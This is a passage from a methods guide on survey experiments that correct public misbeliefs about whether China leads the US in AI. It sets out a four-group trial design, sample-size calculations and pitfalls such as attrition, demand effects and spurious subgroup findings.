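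Two experiments on national standing are relevant, but neither settles the question. *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2024) used parallel surveys in the United States and China to study how a possible shift in power between the two countries affects support for freer trade between them. The results supported the idea that citizens of a rising power favour cooperation more than citizens of a declining one. Americans who learn that their lead in AI has grown might therefore be more open to dealing with China, although people can favour trade and still want to win in AI.

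The other experiment took place in China in the spring of 2021, when most people there overestimated how favourably the rest of the world saw their country. Learning the real poll results changed participants' factual beliefs by more than 20 percentage points. Their evaluations of China, its system of government and its prospects changed by only five or six points, and most of the effect remained two to four weeks later.

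A writer therefore can't assume that correcting the race claim's factual errors will make people more cautious about AI, or more hawkish.

### What counts as success

A correction has succeeded if it replaces a false belief with an accurate one, even if nobody changes their mind about policy. Someone can learn that American models lead and still want the same laws, because their support may rest on fears about jobs, distrust of companies or how bad they think it would be to come second. An organisation that counts such a correction as a failure is measuring persuasion, and it will be tempted to rewrite the fact until people draw the conclusion it prefers.

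If support for a law rises while people's beliefs stay just as wrong, the text has persuaded them without correcting their misconceptions.

A correction can move people away from the original error without making them accurate, because some may adopt the opposite error. Suppose 40 of 100 people think China has the best models, and 5 think Chinese models are many years behind. After a clumsy correction, 10 hold the first belief and 25 hold the second. A researcher who asks only about the first belief will report a fall from 40 to 10, although the total number of people who are wrong fell only from 45 to 35.

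For questions with a numerical answer, researchers can calculate how much of the gap between belief and truth a correction closed:

share of the gap closed = (change in the corrected group − change in the control group) ÷ (true value − first answer)

For example, a survey could ask how many of the top ten models in the December 8 ranking came from American companies. The right answer is ten. Suppose both groups first guess four on average, which is six too low. If the second guesses average 8.5 in the corrected group and 4.5 in the control group, the correction closed (4.5 − 0.5) ÷ 6, or about two-thirds, of the gap. The researcher subtracts the control group's change because people sometimes give a better answer just from thinking about the question again. Haaland and colleagues list experiments on inflation, house prices and recessions in which this share ranged from 0.18 to about 0.8.

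### A trial, step by step

The trial below tests a correction of the belief that China has the most capable AI models. The same design would work equally well for the belief that China never planned to lead the world in AI.

1. Fix the right answer. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026) offers national figures to compare with, but the trial needs a question about a named ranking on a stated date.

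2. Register the plan before collecting any data. The plan should state the groups, the exact questions, the main comparisons, the sample size and any subgroups.

3. Ask everyone the main questions about a week before they read anything. These answers show who holds the false belief and how firmly. If only 36% of the sample hold it and the correction affects nobody else, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations among them will look like 0.11 in the whole sample. The plan can name the misinformed as the main group to analyse.

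4. Assign people at random to one of four groups.

| Group | What people read | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An article of similar length on an unrelated subject | Shows how answers change without a correction |
| Fact only | The correction, with its date and source | Compared with the control group, shows the effect of the fact |
| Fact and framing | The correction, then a passage on the danger that AI poses to both countries | Compared with fact only, shows what the framing adds |
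| Fact, framing and reply | The same texts, then a passage on the risk of losing the lead | Compared with the group that saw no reply, shows how much of the framing's effect survives an opposing message |

5. Ask about preferences first, then forecasts, then facts. A quiz on the correction immediately before a question about policy would remind people what the researcher is interested in. The questions about safety tests in the model questionnaire would serve for the preference and the forecast.

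6. Ask the same questions again about three weeks later, since most corrections fade. The factual question must still give the original date, so that nobody loses a point for knowing about a newer ranking. Afterwards, give everyone the facts, including the control group.

Giving the control group an unrelated article solves a problem in the German experiment, where the comparison group read nothing. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned a similar control for a June 2026 trial of whether economic literacy changes what people think about AI and jobs. Their control group would watch a video about the Coase theorem, an economic idea about bargaining and property rights, while the other groups watched videos on how technology replaces or assists workers.

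The framing and the reply in the table favour different policies, and their order may affect the results. A campaign group that always puts its preferred framing first will learn how to persuade people, but not whether the opposite framing works just as well. A fair trial would reverse the two passages for a random half of the last two groups and analyse each order separately, so those groups would need to be twice as large.

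The three kinds of answer can move independently, and the combinations mean different things.

| Factual belief | Forecast about safety tests | Support for the tests | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Unchanged | Unchanged | The correction worked, and people's policy views rest on something else |
| More accurate | Changed | Unchanged | People drew a wider conclusion from the fact, but it didn't decide their view of the tests |
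| More accurate | Unchanged | Changed | The fact affected how much people fear losing or want to keep the lead |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | The text persuaded people without correcting them |
| Less accurate | Any | Any | The correction failed, whatever it did for the policy |

### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

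Here *d* is the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect, in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from two conventions. A result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which gives 1.96. The trial should also have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, which gives 0.84. Their sum is 2.8, and 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7.

| Smallest effect to detect | People per group who finish | People per group to recruit, if 30% drop out | Recruits for all four groups |
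|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 | 2,240 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 | 8,960 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least the sample size in the middle row, because experiments of this kind often find no effect on attitudes, and researchers can't distinguish no effect from a modest one with a small trial.

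A trial that measures only factual beliefs can be fairly small, since corrections often change those a lot. A trial that measures policy views needs the larger sample in the bottom row of the table. The housing corrections changed support by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the German groups, with about 600 people each, could reliably detect only effects of 0.16 or more. Bottan and Preuss planned for 250 people in each main group, and the public version of their registration leaves the smallest detectable effect blank. The formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.25 standard deviations for groups of that size, though comparisons that combine several groups could detect smaller effects.

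Adjusting for people's answers from the week before can reduce the number of people a study needs. If their earlier answers about safety tests have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, the required sample shrinks to 1 − 0.7², or about half, of its original size, from 1,570 people to roughly 800.

A researcher who finds no significant change should report the confidence interval and compare it with the smallest effect that would matter. An interval from −0.03 to 0.04 is good evidence that a correction had little or no effect on policy views, but one from −0.2 to 0.3 is too wide to show much.

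### False signs of success

People sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just read that American models lead, and is then asked which country leads, can tell which answer is expected even if they don't believe the article. Haaland and colleagues find that this usually has limited effects in online surveys, but that it could matter more on sensitive subjects. They suggest presenting the follow-up as a separate study, with a different consent form and some unrelated questions first. A researcher can also ask people to do something, such as sign an anonymous petition, because those who only want to please the researcher are less likely to do it.

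Dropouts can make a correction look more effective than it was. If people who disliked the correction skip the second survey, those who remain are more likely to be the ones it convinced. The researcher should check whether more people left the corrected groups than the control group, and whether those who left had different opinions at the start from those who stayed.

Comparing subgroups often produces chance results. Kaeppel and colleagues found that the effects on perceived benefits were concentrated among men. They looked for differences by gender, region, political orientation and the size of people's initial error, across three texts and two outcomes, making 24 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be statistically significant about 71% of the time. They found no difference by political orientation, which their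 registered plan named as the main subgroup to examine. They label the result for men exploratory, which is the right description until another experiment repeats it.

Testing whether a correction affects men and women differently also takes far more people than testing whether it works on average. In a sample that is half men and half women, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two effects takes about 6,280 people in each group, four times as many as detecting an average effect of 0.1. Studies behind headlines that a correction "works only on men" are usually much too small to show this.

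Questions that assume a trade-off can also mislead. Suppose a correction explains that some safety tests take only a few days. Afterwards, more people choose strict rules "even if" the United States loses its lead, in a question like the one Swartz describes. They may now care more about safety than about winning, or they may have stopped believing that the rules would endanger the lead and so ignored the second half of the question. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by separately asking people whether they expect strict rules to make the United States lose its lead.

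### False signs of backfire

The same problems can make a harmless correction look harmful. A researcher who checks 24 subgroups will probably find one that seems to have moved the wrong way. Regression to the mean will also make people who started with unusually accurate answers do slightly worse the second time. Researchers can detect this regression by checking the control group, where people who started with unusually accurate answers will also do slightly worse, even though they never read the correction.

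A correction can succeed in making a belief more accurate even if it moves policy views in a direction the sponsor dislikes. For example, an organisation that favours safety tests might correct the belief that Chinese models are many years behind. People learn that the gap is a matter of months, and support for the tests falls. The organisation may call this a backfire, but people changed their minds because they learned something true. Similarly, a group that wants faster development might tell people that the United States is ahead, only for them to decide that the country has room to slow down. If the sponsor responds by withdrawing the correction, the public will return to the false belief.
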